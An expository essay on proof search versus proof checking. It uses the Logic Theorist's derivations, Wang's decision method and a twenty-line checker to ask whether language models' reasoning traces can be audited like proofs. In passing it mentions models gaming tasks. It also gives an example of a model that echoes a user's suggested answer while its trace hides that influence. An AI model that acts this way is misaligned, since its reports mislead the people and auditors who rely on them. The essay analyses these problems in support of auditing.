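# Proof search and proof checking: what the Logic Theorist's derivations can and cannot teach about auditing language models' reasoning traces

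## Finding a proof, checking a proof, and auditing a reasoning trace

Proof search means looking for a derivation of a given statement by any method, reliable or not. Proof checking means testing each step of a finished derivation against fixed rules, regardless of how anyone found it. The Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1956, searched for proofs of theorems in logic using heuristics, which may solve a problem but are not guaranteed to. Its output, though, was a list of steps that anyone who knew the rules could check without knowing anything about the search.

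Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write out steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and already use it as evidence. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who read traces to catch models gaming their tasks and to reconstruct what large groups of interacting AI agents did. A trace can look much like a proof, but it is less clear how far an auditor may treat it as one. To answer that, we first need to know what made the Logic Theorist's output testable.

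### A set of candidates and a test

In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon defined a problem as a set of candidate solutions plus a test that each candidate either passes or fails. Solving the problem means finding a candidate that passes. In their example of a combination safe, the candidates are all the settings of the dials, and the test is whether the door opens.

If the safe has four dials with a hundred numbers each, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, possible settings. A burglar who works through them in order can expect to try about half. At five seconds a try, that takes nearly eight years of continuous work, while the owner needs five seconds. Both run the same test, but the burglar has to run it far more often. A fifth dial would make the burglar's job a hundred times longer and add perhaps a second to the owner's. The door also opens for the right setting whether the person at the dial remembered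 it, worked it out or guessed. So the generator, meaning whatever supplies the candidates, can be very unreliable as long as the test is reliable.

Logic has a problem like opening the safe, which is to decide whether a formula built from *n* true-or-false statements can be made true by some assignment of values to those statements. Testing one assignment takes time roughly proportional to the formula's length, but there are 2ⁿ assignments, more than a million billion when *n* is 50. The exponential time hypothesis was the conjecture that, in the worst case, settling the question takes exponential time. It is false, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*; an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. The new algorithm is little help in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the refutation's own parameters that the better of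 the algorithm's two versions is still an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula of that size.

Checking an answer is not always easier than finding one, however. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives sudoku as a standard example of a puzzle that is slow to solve and quick to check, then lists tasks that lack this asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. For example, anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance.

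A written proof is preparation of that kind, done by the person making the claim. A theorem may be very hard to test on its own, but a derivation reduces the job to checking a list of steps.

### Derivation, validity, soundness

Here is about the smallest argument that shows the parts:

1. The keys are in the coat or in the car.
2. The keys are not in the coat.
3. So the keys are in the car.

The first two lines are premises, the statements from which the argument starts, and the third is its conclusion. The move to line 3 relies on a rule of inference, a pattern that permits a new statement given certain others. This rule lets us write "B" given "A or B" and "not A", whatever statements A and B stand for. An axiom is a statement that a system accepts without proof, so any argument in the system may start from it. A derivation is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, an accepted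 theorem, or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier statements. When an argument starts from its own premises, as this one does, they take the place of the axioms.

A person checks a derivation line by line, confirming that each line is either an allowed starting point or follows from earlier lines by the rule it cites. This only requires comparing the shapes of the formulas, so it takes patience but no insight, and someone who didn't know what the formulas meant could do it.

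A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid step can still have a false conclusion if a premise is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example of an argument that every toaster is made of gold and anything golden can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. An invalid step can also have true premises and a true conclusion, so a true conclusion does not show that the steps leading to it are valid. In the article's example, all popes reside at the Vatican, John Paul II resides at the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. Every line was true while he was pope, but the argument is invalid because the same pattern would prove that the Earth is a basketball, given that all basketballs are round and so is the Earth.

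"Sound" is more ambiguous. Philosophers call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true, so the toaster argument is unsound. Logicians also apply the word to a deductive system. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), soundness means that an argument is derivable in the system only if it is valid, so no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Similarly, a checking program is sound if it never accepts an invalid derivation. A sound checker will accept the toaster argument because it tests the steps and takes the premises as given. It may also reject valid derivations, and a program that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Modern proof assistants leave the whole decision to one small program, the kernel, so that people have to trust only that program.

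### What a reasoning trace is

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides an exchange between a user and a model into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. Many recent models mark the boundary between the trace and the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents the output as a sequence of sentences *R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ* between an opening and a closing marker, followed by the answer *A*.

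The model produces all of it, trace and answer alike, by the same loop. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where *S₀* is the user's input, *M* is the model, and ⊕ means "put on the end". At each turn the model takes in the whole text so far and adds one token, a word or a piece of one. Only the text carries information from one turn to the next. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds, and who in each interval can read the board and add a single word.

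No step in the loop compares a new sentence with a list of permitted moves, and training need not add such a comparison. Puduppully and colleagues point out that prominent published recipes, such as the one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reward a model for a correct answer in the right format and do not directly assess the content of the trace. Such training rewards text that helps the model reach correct answers, whether or not that text forms an argument.

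A reasoning trace mixes several kinds of sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the sentences of twenty traces into eight kinds. The traces came from ten hard mathematics problems and averaged 144 sentences. About a third of the sentences were calculation and a fifth were recalled facts or formulas. Plans and expressions of doubt each made up around 15%, with doubt including the "Wait…" that a model often writes when it backtracks. These figures come from one fairly small model working on mathematics, where one would expect more calculation than in, say, a trace about a contract.

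One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first guesses 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. A false start like that would invalidate a derivation, where every line has to be correct. Failing a trace over a guess that the model later withdraws would be unreasonable, but ignoring such guesses requires someone to decide which sentences are part of the argument.

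Even the division of a trace into steps is a choice. Lee and Hockenmaier describe evaluators who split traces at every sentence or every blank line, so a "step" in one trace may contain far more than a step in another. The steps are also written in ordinary prose, which can be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy". If John is a bachelor and Joe is crazy, the sentence is true on one reading and false on the other. Formal languages use brackets to prevent this ambiguity, but a checker for prose would first have to determine which reading is meant.

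Outside auditors may not be able to see a model's reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its developer documentation, describes a process much like the one above, in which Claude restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. Developers can see at most a summary written by a different model, so auditors outside Anthropic cannot check the trace itself. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, its models' reasoning tokens are not visible through its programming interface. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral did expose the raw text as of March 2026, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026).

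### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor who has the full text can ask whether each step follows from what came before. The auditor can also ask whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion answers the user's question, since a valid argument can start from a misreading or reach an irrelevant conclusion. Finally, the auditor can ask whether the trace reports what actually produced the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it does.

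The answers can differ. For example, suppose a car park charges £3 for each hour or part of an hour, and a user asks a model what a driver owes for parking from 9:10 to 11:30. The stay lasts 2 hours 20 minutes, which counts as three hours, so the driver owes £9.

Suppose the model writes that the stay counts as three hours, that the rate is £4 an hour, and that the driver therefore owes £12. The conclusion follows, but the rate is wrong. A checker that tested only whether each step follows from earlier ones would pass this trace. It would also pass a trace that used the right rate and correctly concluded that the driver has paid for 40 unused minutes, even though that was not the question.

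Suppose instead that the model writes that 9:10 to 11:30 is three hours, and that three hours at £3 comes to £9. The answer is right even though the subtraction is wrong. If the model reached £9 this way, the trace is still faithful, because it accurately records the mistake the model made.

In the last version, the trace goes from 2 hours 20 minutes to three chargeable hours to £9. The premises are true, each step follows, and the conclusion answers the question. But the user had added, "I think it's £9", and the model would have given whatever figure the user suggested, even £12, with working to support it. The trace leaves out the user's suggestion, which determined the answer.

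The literature does not separate these questions cleanly. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish groundedness (whether a step fits the facts in the query), validity, and utility (whether a step helps towards the correct answer). They also found that "faithfulness" is used in two senses. The more common is consistency with the query and the earlier steps, which belongs with the auditor's questions about premises and steps. The other is accuracy about the model's internal process, which is the sense that matters for the user's £9.

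Right answers with bad steps are easy to find outside the invented car park example. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems whose quantities and dependencies are all known, so a program can check a trace line by line. One problem concerns manatees in a salt marsh. To count the organs in each manatee, the trace must add the number of salivary glands to the number of ilea (parts of the gut). Each manatee has 21 salivary glands, and the marsh also has 21 manatees. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead gets the right total, but the checker rejects it because it used the wrong quantity.

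The models were trained only on valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations they got 58% of the answers right, and 31.6% of those right answers came with invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces had correct form and arithmetic and were wrong only about what depended on what, a fault a skimming reader would miss. These models are tiny by current standards, so the percentage itself doesn't carry over to the systems people use. The checker also ignores which operation combines two quantities, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a similar pattern in ProcessBench, a 2024 test of error-finding in mathematical solutions, where invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

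Neither figure is direct evidence about faithfulness, which Puduppully and colleagues say explicitly they did not measure. A model may produce an invalid trace even when its internal computation is sound. Levy and colleagues argue the converse, that a correct trace may not explain the computation, using the Catalan numbers, where each term depends on all the earlier ones: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes 42 this way has to write down the five numbers before it, and each is correct and necessary. But few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how the program got 42, because the list contains only the results the program needed later and leaves out the multiplication and addition in between.

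Readers of the Logic Theorist's proofs could rely on the rules without trusting the program. To audit a language model's reasoning trace in the same way, an auditor needs a checker whose verdict does not depend on trusting the model that wrote the trace. Which of the three questions could such a checker answer?

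## How the Logic Theorist searched, and what it printed

The Logic Theorist worked on the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. The chapter has about sixty theorems on statements joined by "or", "not" and "implies". *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) presented the program as instructions for an abstract machine that nobody had built. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reports that Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students first acted the program out by hand. A rewritten version found its first proof on the RAND Corporation's JOHNNIAC computer in August 1956. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1957) reported how that version performed and is the source of the figures usually quoted about the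 Logic Theorist.

### The methods

The formulas need three symbols: ~p for "not p", p ∨ q for "p or q, or both", and p ⊃ q for "p implies q". *Principia* defines p ⊃ q as ~p ∨ q, so either may replace the other anywhere. It starts from five axioms:

- 1.2: (A ∨ A) ⊃ A
- 1.3: B ⊃ (A ∨ B)
- 1.4: (A ∨ B) ⊃ (B ∨ A)
- 1.5: (A ∨ (B ∨ C)) ⊃ (B ∨ (A ∨ C))
- 1.6: (B ⊃ C) ⊃ ((A ∨ B) ⊃ (A ∨ C))

A capital letter can stand for any statement, as long as the same statement replaces every occurrence of that letter in a formula. The small letters p, q and r in a theorem the program is trying to prove stay fixed.

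The program kept a list of theorems it could use. For each new theorem, the list held the axioms and every earlier theorem in the chapter, including those the program had failed to prove.

The Logic Theorist first tried substitution. It looked for a listed axiom or theorem that would become the goal once suitable statements replaced its letters. For example, theorem 2.02, q ⊃ (p ⊃ q), can be proved from axiom 1.3, B ⊃ (A ∨ B). Both have ⊃ as their main connective. Replacing B with q makes the left sides identical and leaves A ∨ q to compare with p ⊃ q on the right. These have different connectives, but p ⊃ q is defined as ~p ∨ q, so replacing A with ~p completes the proof. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this comparison matching. It works out the required substitution from the two formulas instead of trying one substitution after another.

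If no listed theorem matched, the program looked for an easier problem whose solution would also solve the original one. The rule of detachment, or modus ponens, lets us infer B from A and A ⊃ B. The program used this rule backwards by looking for a listed theorem of the form A ⊃ B whose right side matched the goal. It then made the left side, with the same substitutions, its subproblem.

The chaining methods apply when the goal is an implication, say a ⊃ c. Forward chaining finds a listed theorem a ⊃ b and leaves b ⊃ c to prove. Backward chaining finds b ⊃ c and leaves a ⊃ b. Either will prove 2.08, p ⊃ p. Forward chaining from 2.07, A ⊃ (A ∨ A), leaves (p ∨ p) ⊃ p, which is axiom 1.2 with p for A. Backward chaining from axiom 1.2 leaves p ⊃ (p ∨ p), which is 2.07 with p for A. *Principia* has no rule of chaining, but Moews and Shrager note that its theorems 2.05 and 2.06 justify the step.

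The program applied these methods in a fixed order:

1. Try substitution on the goal, using every theorem on the list.
2. Try detachment with every theorem on the list. Whenever this produces a subproblem, try substitution on it at once. If that fails, put it on a list of subproblems.
3. Do the same with forward chaining, then with backward chaining.
4. Take the next untried subproblem from the list and apply the same methods to it.

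Once substitution worked on any subproblem, the program had a proof of the original theorem, because each subproblem was linked back to the problem it came from. A run could also end because the program ran out of time, memory or untried subproblems. None of these endings shows that the goal has no proof.

### Theorem 2.45, and two failures

Theorem 2.45 is ~(p ∨ q) ⊃ ~p, which means that if "p or q" is false, then p is false. No listed theorem matches it directly, but the right side of 2.16, (A ⊃ B) ⊃ (~B ⊃ ~A), matches if A becomes p and B becomes p ∨ q. Detachment then leaves the subproblem p ⊃ (p ∨ q). This matches 2.2, A ⊃ (A ∨ B), so the search ends.

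The proof runs in the opposite direction, from accepted theorems to the goal:

1. A ⊃ (A ∨ B) (theorem 2.2)
2. p ⊃ (p ∨ q) (substitution in line 1)
3. (A ⊃ B) ⊃ (~B ⊃ ~A) (theorem 2.16)
4. (p ⊃ (p ∨ q)) ⊃ (~(p ∨ q) ⊃ ~p) (substitution in line 3)
5. ~(p ∨ q) ⊃ ~p (detachment from lines 4 and 2)

The JOHNNIAC took about 12 minutes to find this proof. Before the program reached 2.16, it had used detachment with other theorems and produced subproblems it could not prove by substitution, none of which appear in the five lines.

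Detachment can produce subproblems that are impossible to prove. By the definition of ⊃, theorem 2.45 is the same as ~~(p ∨ q) ∨ ~p, which has the form of the right side of axiom 1.3. Detachment from that axiom would leave ~p to prove. Proving ~p would be enough to prove 2.45, but ~p can't be proved because it is false whenever p is true.

The program failed to prove 2.31, (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) ⊃ ((p ∨ q) ∨ r), which only regroups three statements joined by "or". It stopped after 23 minutes because it had no untried subproblems left, whereas most failed runs ended when time or memory ran out.

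More time would not have helped the program prove 2.13, p ∨ ~~~p. A proof by hand is short. Theorem 2.12, A ⊃ ~~A, gives ~p ⊃ ~~~p. Detachment from axiom 1.6 then gives (p ∨ ~p) ⊃ (p ∨ ~~~p). Since 2.11 is p ∨ ~p, a second detachment gives 2.13. But the program could detach only from implications already on its list, and the implication used in the second detachment has to be derived first. Chaining doesn't apply either, because the definition turns an "or" into an implication only if the left side begins with "not". Detachment from axiom 1.4 does produce a true subproblem, ~~~p ∨ p, or equivalently ~~p ⊃ p, but this is theorem 2.14, which comes next in the chapter and so was not yet on the list.

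### What the program guaranteed

A program could eventually prove any provable theorem by starting from the axioms, deriving everything that follows in one step, then everything that follows in two, and so on, comparing each new formula with the goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, a name that recalls the joke about monkeys typing out every book in the museum. They estimated that proving the chapter's theorems this way would take hundreds of thousands of years of computing.

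The exhaustive algorithm uses the goal only to test whether it has found a proof. The Logic Theorist also used the goal to decide what to try. It worked backwards from the theorem, considering only subproblems whose solution would prove it, and used matching to avoid trying most of the possible substitutions.

The program also saved work by checking whether two formulas were similar before trying to match them, though this could backfire. Their left sides had to agree in depth of nesting, in the number of different letters and in the total number of letters, counting repeats, and so did their right sides. If the formulas failed this test, the program moved on to the next theorem. In substitution, the test cut the number of attempted matches to about a tenth.

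But the similarity test sometimes rejected the formula a proof needed. Theorem 2.07, p ⊃ (p ∨ p), is axiom 1.3 with p substituted for both letters. The right side of the axiom has two different letters and the right side of 2.07 has only one, so the formulas did not count as similar and the program never tried to match them. It found a proof by forward chaining instead, using about five times as much computation.

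The Logic Theorist might miss a proof that existed. It might also derive a subproblem that nobody could prove, leaving the chain back to the original theorem unfinished. And since it stopped at the first proof it found, there might be a shorter one. But its methods did guarantee that if a subproblem is a theorem, so is the problem it came from. This holds for ~p, which can't be proved, as well as for p ⊃ (p ∨ q), which can. A finished proof from the Logic Theorist is therefore as valid as one from the British Museum algorithm, as long as the program carries out its methods correctly.

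### The results of 1957

Newell, Shaw and Simon ran the program on the first 52 theorems of the chapter, and it proved 38. Of those proofs, 17 took one step, 19 took two and 2 took three. A one-step proof is a single substitution. A two-step proof reduces the goal to one subproblem and then finishes by substitution, as in the proof of 2.45.

These searches were shallow. Only two of the proofs needed a subproblem of a subproblem, and nearly half needed no subproblem at all. This is partly because *Principia* arranges its theorems so that later ones follow easily from earlier ones, and the program could use all the earlier ones whether or not it had proved them.

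Even so, most attempts failed. The program tried substitution on 338 subproblems and succeeded on 21, or about one in sixteen. The first success ends a run, so these 21 successes correspond to the 21 proofs of more than one step. The amount of computation also varied a good deal. Theorem 2.17, (~q ⊃ ~p) ⊃ (p ⊃ q), took 89,000 primitive operations, the elementary instructions of the language the program was written in.

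The program's best-known proof is of theorem 2.85, which is not one of the 52. The proof was shorter and more direct than the one in *Principia*, though nothing in the method was designed to find short proofs. Simon showed it to Russell, who was delighted.

### The search record and the proof

The program published in 1956 could not have printed these proofs. When Moews and Shrager set out to run it, they found that it could detect that a proof existed but could not assemble or print the steps, so a reader would have had no proof to check. Moews added instructions that print each step as the program finds it, and wrote a separate program to put the steps together.

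Later versions did print proofs. Stefferud (1963), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, rewrote the program for teaching, in a language called IPL-V. This version prints its search as well as its proof. On theorem 2.55, in a run that Moews and Shrager reproduce, the search went like this:

- The goal is ~p ⊃ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q).
- Rewriting the inner implication gives subproblem 1, ~p ⊃ (~(p ∨ q) ∨ q).
- Another rewriting produces the same formula again, and the program rejects it.
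- Rewriting the main implication gives subproblem 2, ~~p ∨ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q).
- Detachment from theorem 2.53 gives subproblem 3, p ∨ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q), and the program reports that it has found a proof.

Then comes the proof:

1. A ∨ ((A ∨ B) ⊃ B) (theorem 2.25)
2. p ∨ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q) (substitution in line 1)
3. (A ∨ B) ⊃ (~A ⊃ B) (theorem 2.53)
4. ~p ⊃ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q) (detachment from lines 3 and 2)

Only subproblem 3 appears in the proof. A reader checking whether 2.55 is a theorem can ignore the other two subproblems and the rejected duplicate, but needs the first list to learn how the program found the proof. The proof would look the same if the program had gone straight to 2.53 or had tried a thousand other things first.

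The printout does not show the substitution needed to get from line 3 to line 4, which puts p for A and the whole of (p ∨ q) ⊃ q for B. The proof also takes 2.25 and 2.53 as given, which is legitimate because *Principia* proves both before 2.55. But the same version of the program failed to prove either theorem in Moews's runs, and the four lines establish 2.55 only for someone who accepts both.

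A search record is also much harder to assess than a proof. Shrager (2026) learned this while getting the 1963 program to run, as described in *Executable Archaeology*, an earlier paper with the same main title. Shrager had written an interpreter that carries out IPL-V instructions on a modern computer. Once the crashes stopped, the Logic Theorist produced thousands of lines of execution trace but still failed on simple theorems, and it sometimes failed to detect that it had found a proof. Because the program is supposed to explore and back out of dead ends, a wrong turn in the trace could be a bug or the heuristics working as intended. Telling the two apart required following the machine's state and the proof strategy together over tens of thousands of steps. Cliff Shaw had described the same difficulty with the original programs.

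Shrager eventually used two language models, Gemini and Claude, to read the traces. The last fault was in the interpreter's routine for copying lists. Shrager's code seemed to agree with the manual but differed from a 1962 deck of punched cards, and changing one line fixed the fault.

### Running the old programs again

Shrager's version proved 16 of the 23 theorems that it attempted, some of them from later chapters. Moews then ran both the 1956 and the 1963 programs on the original 52 theorems, again allowing each to use every earlier theorem. Moews and Shrager set the results beside those of 1957:

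| Version | Correct proofs out of 52 | 2.13 | 2.17 | 2.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 program, repaired | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| 1957 program, on the JOHNNIAC | 38 | no proof | proof | no proof |
| 1963 teaching version | 33, plus 2 doubtful | doubtful | no proof | no proof |

The score of 40 does not show that the 1956 program was better than its successor, because Moews stopped it from starting new subproblems after 50 attempts at substitution, while the time and memory limits of the 1957 runs are unknown. Moews also had to repair the program. The published substitution routine could replace a letter with a formula containing that same letter, then repeat the replacement inside the new formula endlessly. Moews prevented this by keeping the letters in subproblems fixed, and also rewrote parts of the chaining method.

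The 1963 version may have scored lower partly because it handles the definition of ⊃ differently. The 1956 program applies the definition silently during matching, while the 1963 version treats each rewriting as a separate move that can use up a subproblem, as it did twice on 2.55. Moews's runs limited the 1963 version to 50 subproblems and 50 substitutions.

One of the Logic Theorist's two doubtful proofs is of 2.2, p ⊃ (p ∨ q). The proof lists (c ∨ p) ⊃ (p ∨ q) as a substitution into axiom 1.4, but the axiom only allows (c ∨ p) ⊃ (p ∨ c). The letter c is left over from an earlier step and may stand for anything, so a charitable reader can repair the proof by replacing c with q throughout, though the program did not make that replacement.

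The other doubtful proof is of 2.13, the theorem that the Logic Theorist's methods cannot prove. The 1963 version proves it because its chaining code is wrong. Correct chaining infers q ⊃ s from q ⊃ r and r ⊃ s. Stefferud's code also allows other connectives in place of the first ⊃, as long as the conclusion has the same one. With "or" the inference happens to be valid, since q ∨ s follows from q ∨ r and r ⊃ s. The program applies this pattern to p ∨ ~p and ~p ⊃ ~~~p, and so proves 2.13 by a valid step that its authors did not intend it to use.

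With "if and only if", written ≡, the same pattern is invalid, so the 1963 version can print wrong proofs. Shrager had already published one, a proof of theorem 4.25, p ≡ (p ∨ p), as an example of the program's more complex work. The printed proof derives p ⊃ (p ∨ p) from 2.2, takes p ≡ p from theorem 4.20, and chains the two. Shrager's commentary justifies the last step on the grounds that both p ⊃ (p ∨ p) and its converse, (p ∨ p) ⊃ p, have been established. But the proof never establishes the converse, which is easy to miss because the theorem is true.

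The guarantee about each link applies to the methods as described, but a program meant to follow those methods may have a bug. A reader who checked the printed lines against the rules would have caught the error in 4.25 without reading any of the roughly 3,000 lines of Stefferud's program.

### Wang's objection

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved the same 52 theorems in under five minutes on an IBM 704. Most of that time went on reading the input and printing the results, and the proving took less than half a minute. The program proved 2.45 in about 3 seconds and 2.31, on which the Logic Theorist had failed after 23 minutes, in about 6. Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, also reports that it proved all of the more than 200 theorems in *Principia*'s first five chapters in about 37 minutes, with less than 3 minutes spent on proving.

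Wang's program used a decision method, which always finishes and always gives the right answer. It works on lines with formulas on either side of an arrow. Such a line means that if everything to the left of the arrow is true, then at least one formula to the right is true. Each rule removes one connective and leaves one or two simpler lines, which together are equivalent to the line before. When no connectives remain, a line is valid exactly when some letter appears on both sides. For 2.45 the method gives:

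- ~(p ∨ q) → ~p
- → ~p, p ∨ q
- p → p ∨ q
- p → p, q

The first two moves each take a formula beginning with "not" across the arrow and drop the "not". The third splits the "or". The letter p is now on both sides, so the theorem holds, and reading the lines from bottom to top gives a proof.

If the starting formula is not a theorem, the method yields a counterexample. For (p ∨ q) ⊃ p, it would produce the two lines p → p and q → p. No letter appears on both sides of the second line, so the formula is false when q is true and p is false. If the Logic Theorist had tried a formula that was not a theorem, it could only have stopped without a proof, just as it did on 2.31.

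Wang concluded that the comparison revealed "a fundamental inadequacy" in the approach of Newell, Shaw and Simon. They had rejected standard algorithms such as truth tables, which test every combination of true and false, because these do not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. They had added that automatic procedures that do produce such proofs would take thousands of years to prove 2.45. Wang replied that they had compared their approach with a particularly inefficient algorithm. Wang's own algorithm proved 2.45 in less than a quarter of a second of computing time, and Wang saw no reason to consider that proof less acceptable.

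The times reflect differences in computers and programming languages as well as in the two methods. The programs ran on different computers, and the Logic Theorist's language was interpreted, meaning that another program had to decode each instruction as it ran. *A Fortran-Compiled List-Processing Language*, which describes a language made for a program that proved geometry theorems, puts Wang's advantage at between a thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold and attributes much of it to this kind of overhead. Still, a faster computer would not have helped with 2.13, which Wang's method proves routinely.

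Wang anticipated the complaint that the comparison was unfair because the two approaches were so different. Newell, Shaw and Simon could reply that they were studying heuristics. They presented their work as a case study in problem solving and later compared the program with people thinking aloud. A decision method for this one branch of logic would have been little help in understanding how anyone solves a problem without one.

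That is a fair defence of the research, but it does not make this chapter of *Principia* a good place to demonstrate heuristics. Wang thought the case for them should be made later, on problems with no efficient general algorithm, such as those in number theory. He was right that the Logic Theorist was a poor way to prove these 52 theorems.

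## How an independent proof checker works

Wang disagreed with Newell, Shaw and Simon about how a program should look for proofs, but checking a proof doesn't require settling that dispute. A complete checker for this chapter of *Principia* takes about twenty lines of pseudocode, and it works the same way on a proof from the Logic Theorist as on one from a student.

### A checker in twenty lines

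The checker receives a goal, a proof and a library. The goal is the theorem to be proved, and the library lists the axioms and all the theorems before the goal in the chapter. Each line of the proof has a formula and a reason. The reason either cites a library entry or names one of three moves: substitution, detachment, or replacement, which rewrites ~X ∨ Y as X ⊃ Y or the reverse.

In the pseudocode, "is" means "is the same formula, symbol for symbol".

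```
check(goal, proof, library):
    for each line n of the proof, in order:
        F = the formula on line n
        if the reason cites line n or a later line:
            reject
        if the reason is "theorem k":
            ok = entry k of the library is F
        else if the reason is "substitute S in line i":
            ok = line i, with the changes in S, is F
        else if the reason is "replace at place w in line i":
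            ok = line i, with the part at w rewritten, is F
        else if the reason is "detach from lines i and j":
            ok = line i is (line j) ⊃ F
        else:
            ok = no
        if not ok:
            reject
    if the last line is the goal: accept
    else: reject
```

The proof supplies every substitution, so the checker has nothing to search for. The library has to stop before the goal, because otherwise a one-line proof could cite the goal itself. The last comparison matters because a faulty prover might return a valid proof of an easier statement. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, the documentation of a small teaching prover from 2026, describes how the program guards against this by keeping its own copy of the statement the user first typed and comparing the finished proof with that copy.

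Theorem 2.01, (p ⊃ ~p) ⊃ ~p, means that a statement which implies its own negation is false. The Logic Theorist's proof, as Newell, Shaw and Simon printed it in 1957, has four lines:

1. (A ∨ A) ⊃ A (axiom 1.2)
2. (~A ∨ ~A) ⊃ ~A (substitute ~A for A in line 1)
3. (A ⊃ ~A) ⊃ ~A (replace ∨ with ⊃ in line 2)
4. (p ⊃ ~p) ⊃ ~p (substitute p for A in line 3)

Line 1 matches the library. For line 2, the checker replaces all three As in line 1 with ~A and gets the formula shown. It has to do this in a single pass because ~A itself contains an A, so it could otherwise go on replacing forever, as the published 1956 program could. For line 3, it rewrites ~A ∨ ~A as A ⊃ ~A. For line 4, it replaces A with p, and the result is the goal, so it accepts the proof.

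### A wrong line number and a missing rule

Theorem 2.17, (~q ⊃ ~p) ⊃ (p ⊃ q), has a longer proof:

1. A ⊃ ~~A (theorem 2.12)
2. p ⊃ ~~p (substitute p for A in line 1)
3. (A ⊃ B) ⊃ ((B ⊃ C) ⊃ (A ⊃ C)) (theorem 2.06)
4. (p ⊃ ~~p) ⊃ ((~~p ⊃ q) ⊃ (p ⊃ q)) (substitute p for A, ~~p for B and q for C in line 3)
5. (~~p ⊃ q) ⊃ (p ⊃ q) (detach from lines 4 and 3)
6. (~A ⊃ B) ⊃ (~B ⊃ A) (theorem 2.15)
7. (~q ⊃ ~p) ⊃ (~~p ⊃ q) (substitute q for A and ~p for B in line 6)
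8. (~q ⊃ ~p) ⊃ (p ⊃ q) (chain lines 7 and 5)

The checker rejects this at line 5. A scanned reprint of the 1957 paper gives the reason there as "det. 4 from 3", but the left side of line 4 is p ⊃ ~~p, which is line 2, so the reason should be "det. 4 from 2". The theorem is true and the argument is good. Only the digit is wrong, perhaps through a printer's error. A more forgiving checker could try every earlier line in place of the one cited. It would still be sound, since it would test each candidate, but correcting the digit is easier than writing a longer checker that does a little searching of its own.

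With that fixed, the checker accepts everything up to line 7 and rejects line 8, because it has no rule for chaining. We could add one, but then everyone who relies on the checker would have to satisfy themselves that the new rule is valid. The alternative is to leave the checker alone and expand the step, using theorem 2.06 again:

- Line 8: ((~q ⊃ ~p) ⊃ (~~p ⊃ q)) ⊃ (((~~p ⊃ q) ⊃ (p ⊃ q)) ⊃ ((~q ⊃ ~p) ⊃ (p ⊃ q))) (substitute ~q ⊃ ~p for A, ~~p ⊃ q for B and p ⊃ q for C in line 3)
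- Line 9: ((~~p ⊃ q) ⊃ (p ⊃ q)) ⊃ ((~q ⊃ ~p) ⊃ (p ⊃ q)) (detach from lines 8 and 7)
- Line 10: (~q ⊃ ~p) ⊃ (p ⊃ q) (detach from lines 9 and 5)

The proof is two lines longer and a good deal uglier, but the checker now accepts it.

Expanding chained steps would also have exposed the chaining bug that Moews and Shrager found in the 1963 program. With ≡, the faulty rule infers q ≡ s from q ≡ r and r ⊃ s. Suppose q and r are false and s is true. Then the premise q ≡ r is true because both sides are false, and the premise r ⊃ s is true because its left side is false, but the conclusion q ≡ s is false.

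The faulty rule can even derive a falsehood from theorems. Both p ≡ p and p ⊃ (p ∨ q) are theorems, but the rule uses them to derive p ≡ (p ∨ q), which is false when p is false and q is true. The program's bad proof of 4.25 has this form, with p in place of q.

Our checker rejects every chained line until somebody expands it. For a chain of implications, theorem 2.06 supplies the expansion, as it did for 2.17. For "or", axiom 1.6 does. For ≡ there is no general expansion to find, because the checker's rules never lead from truth to falsehood. (A checker for 4.25 would also need the definitions of "and" and ≡ for its replacement rule.)

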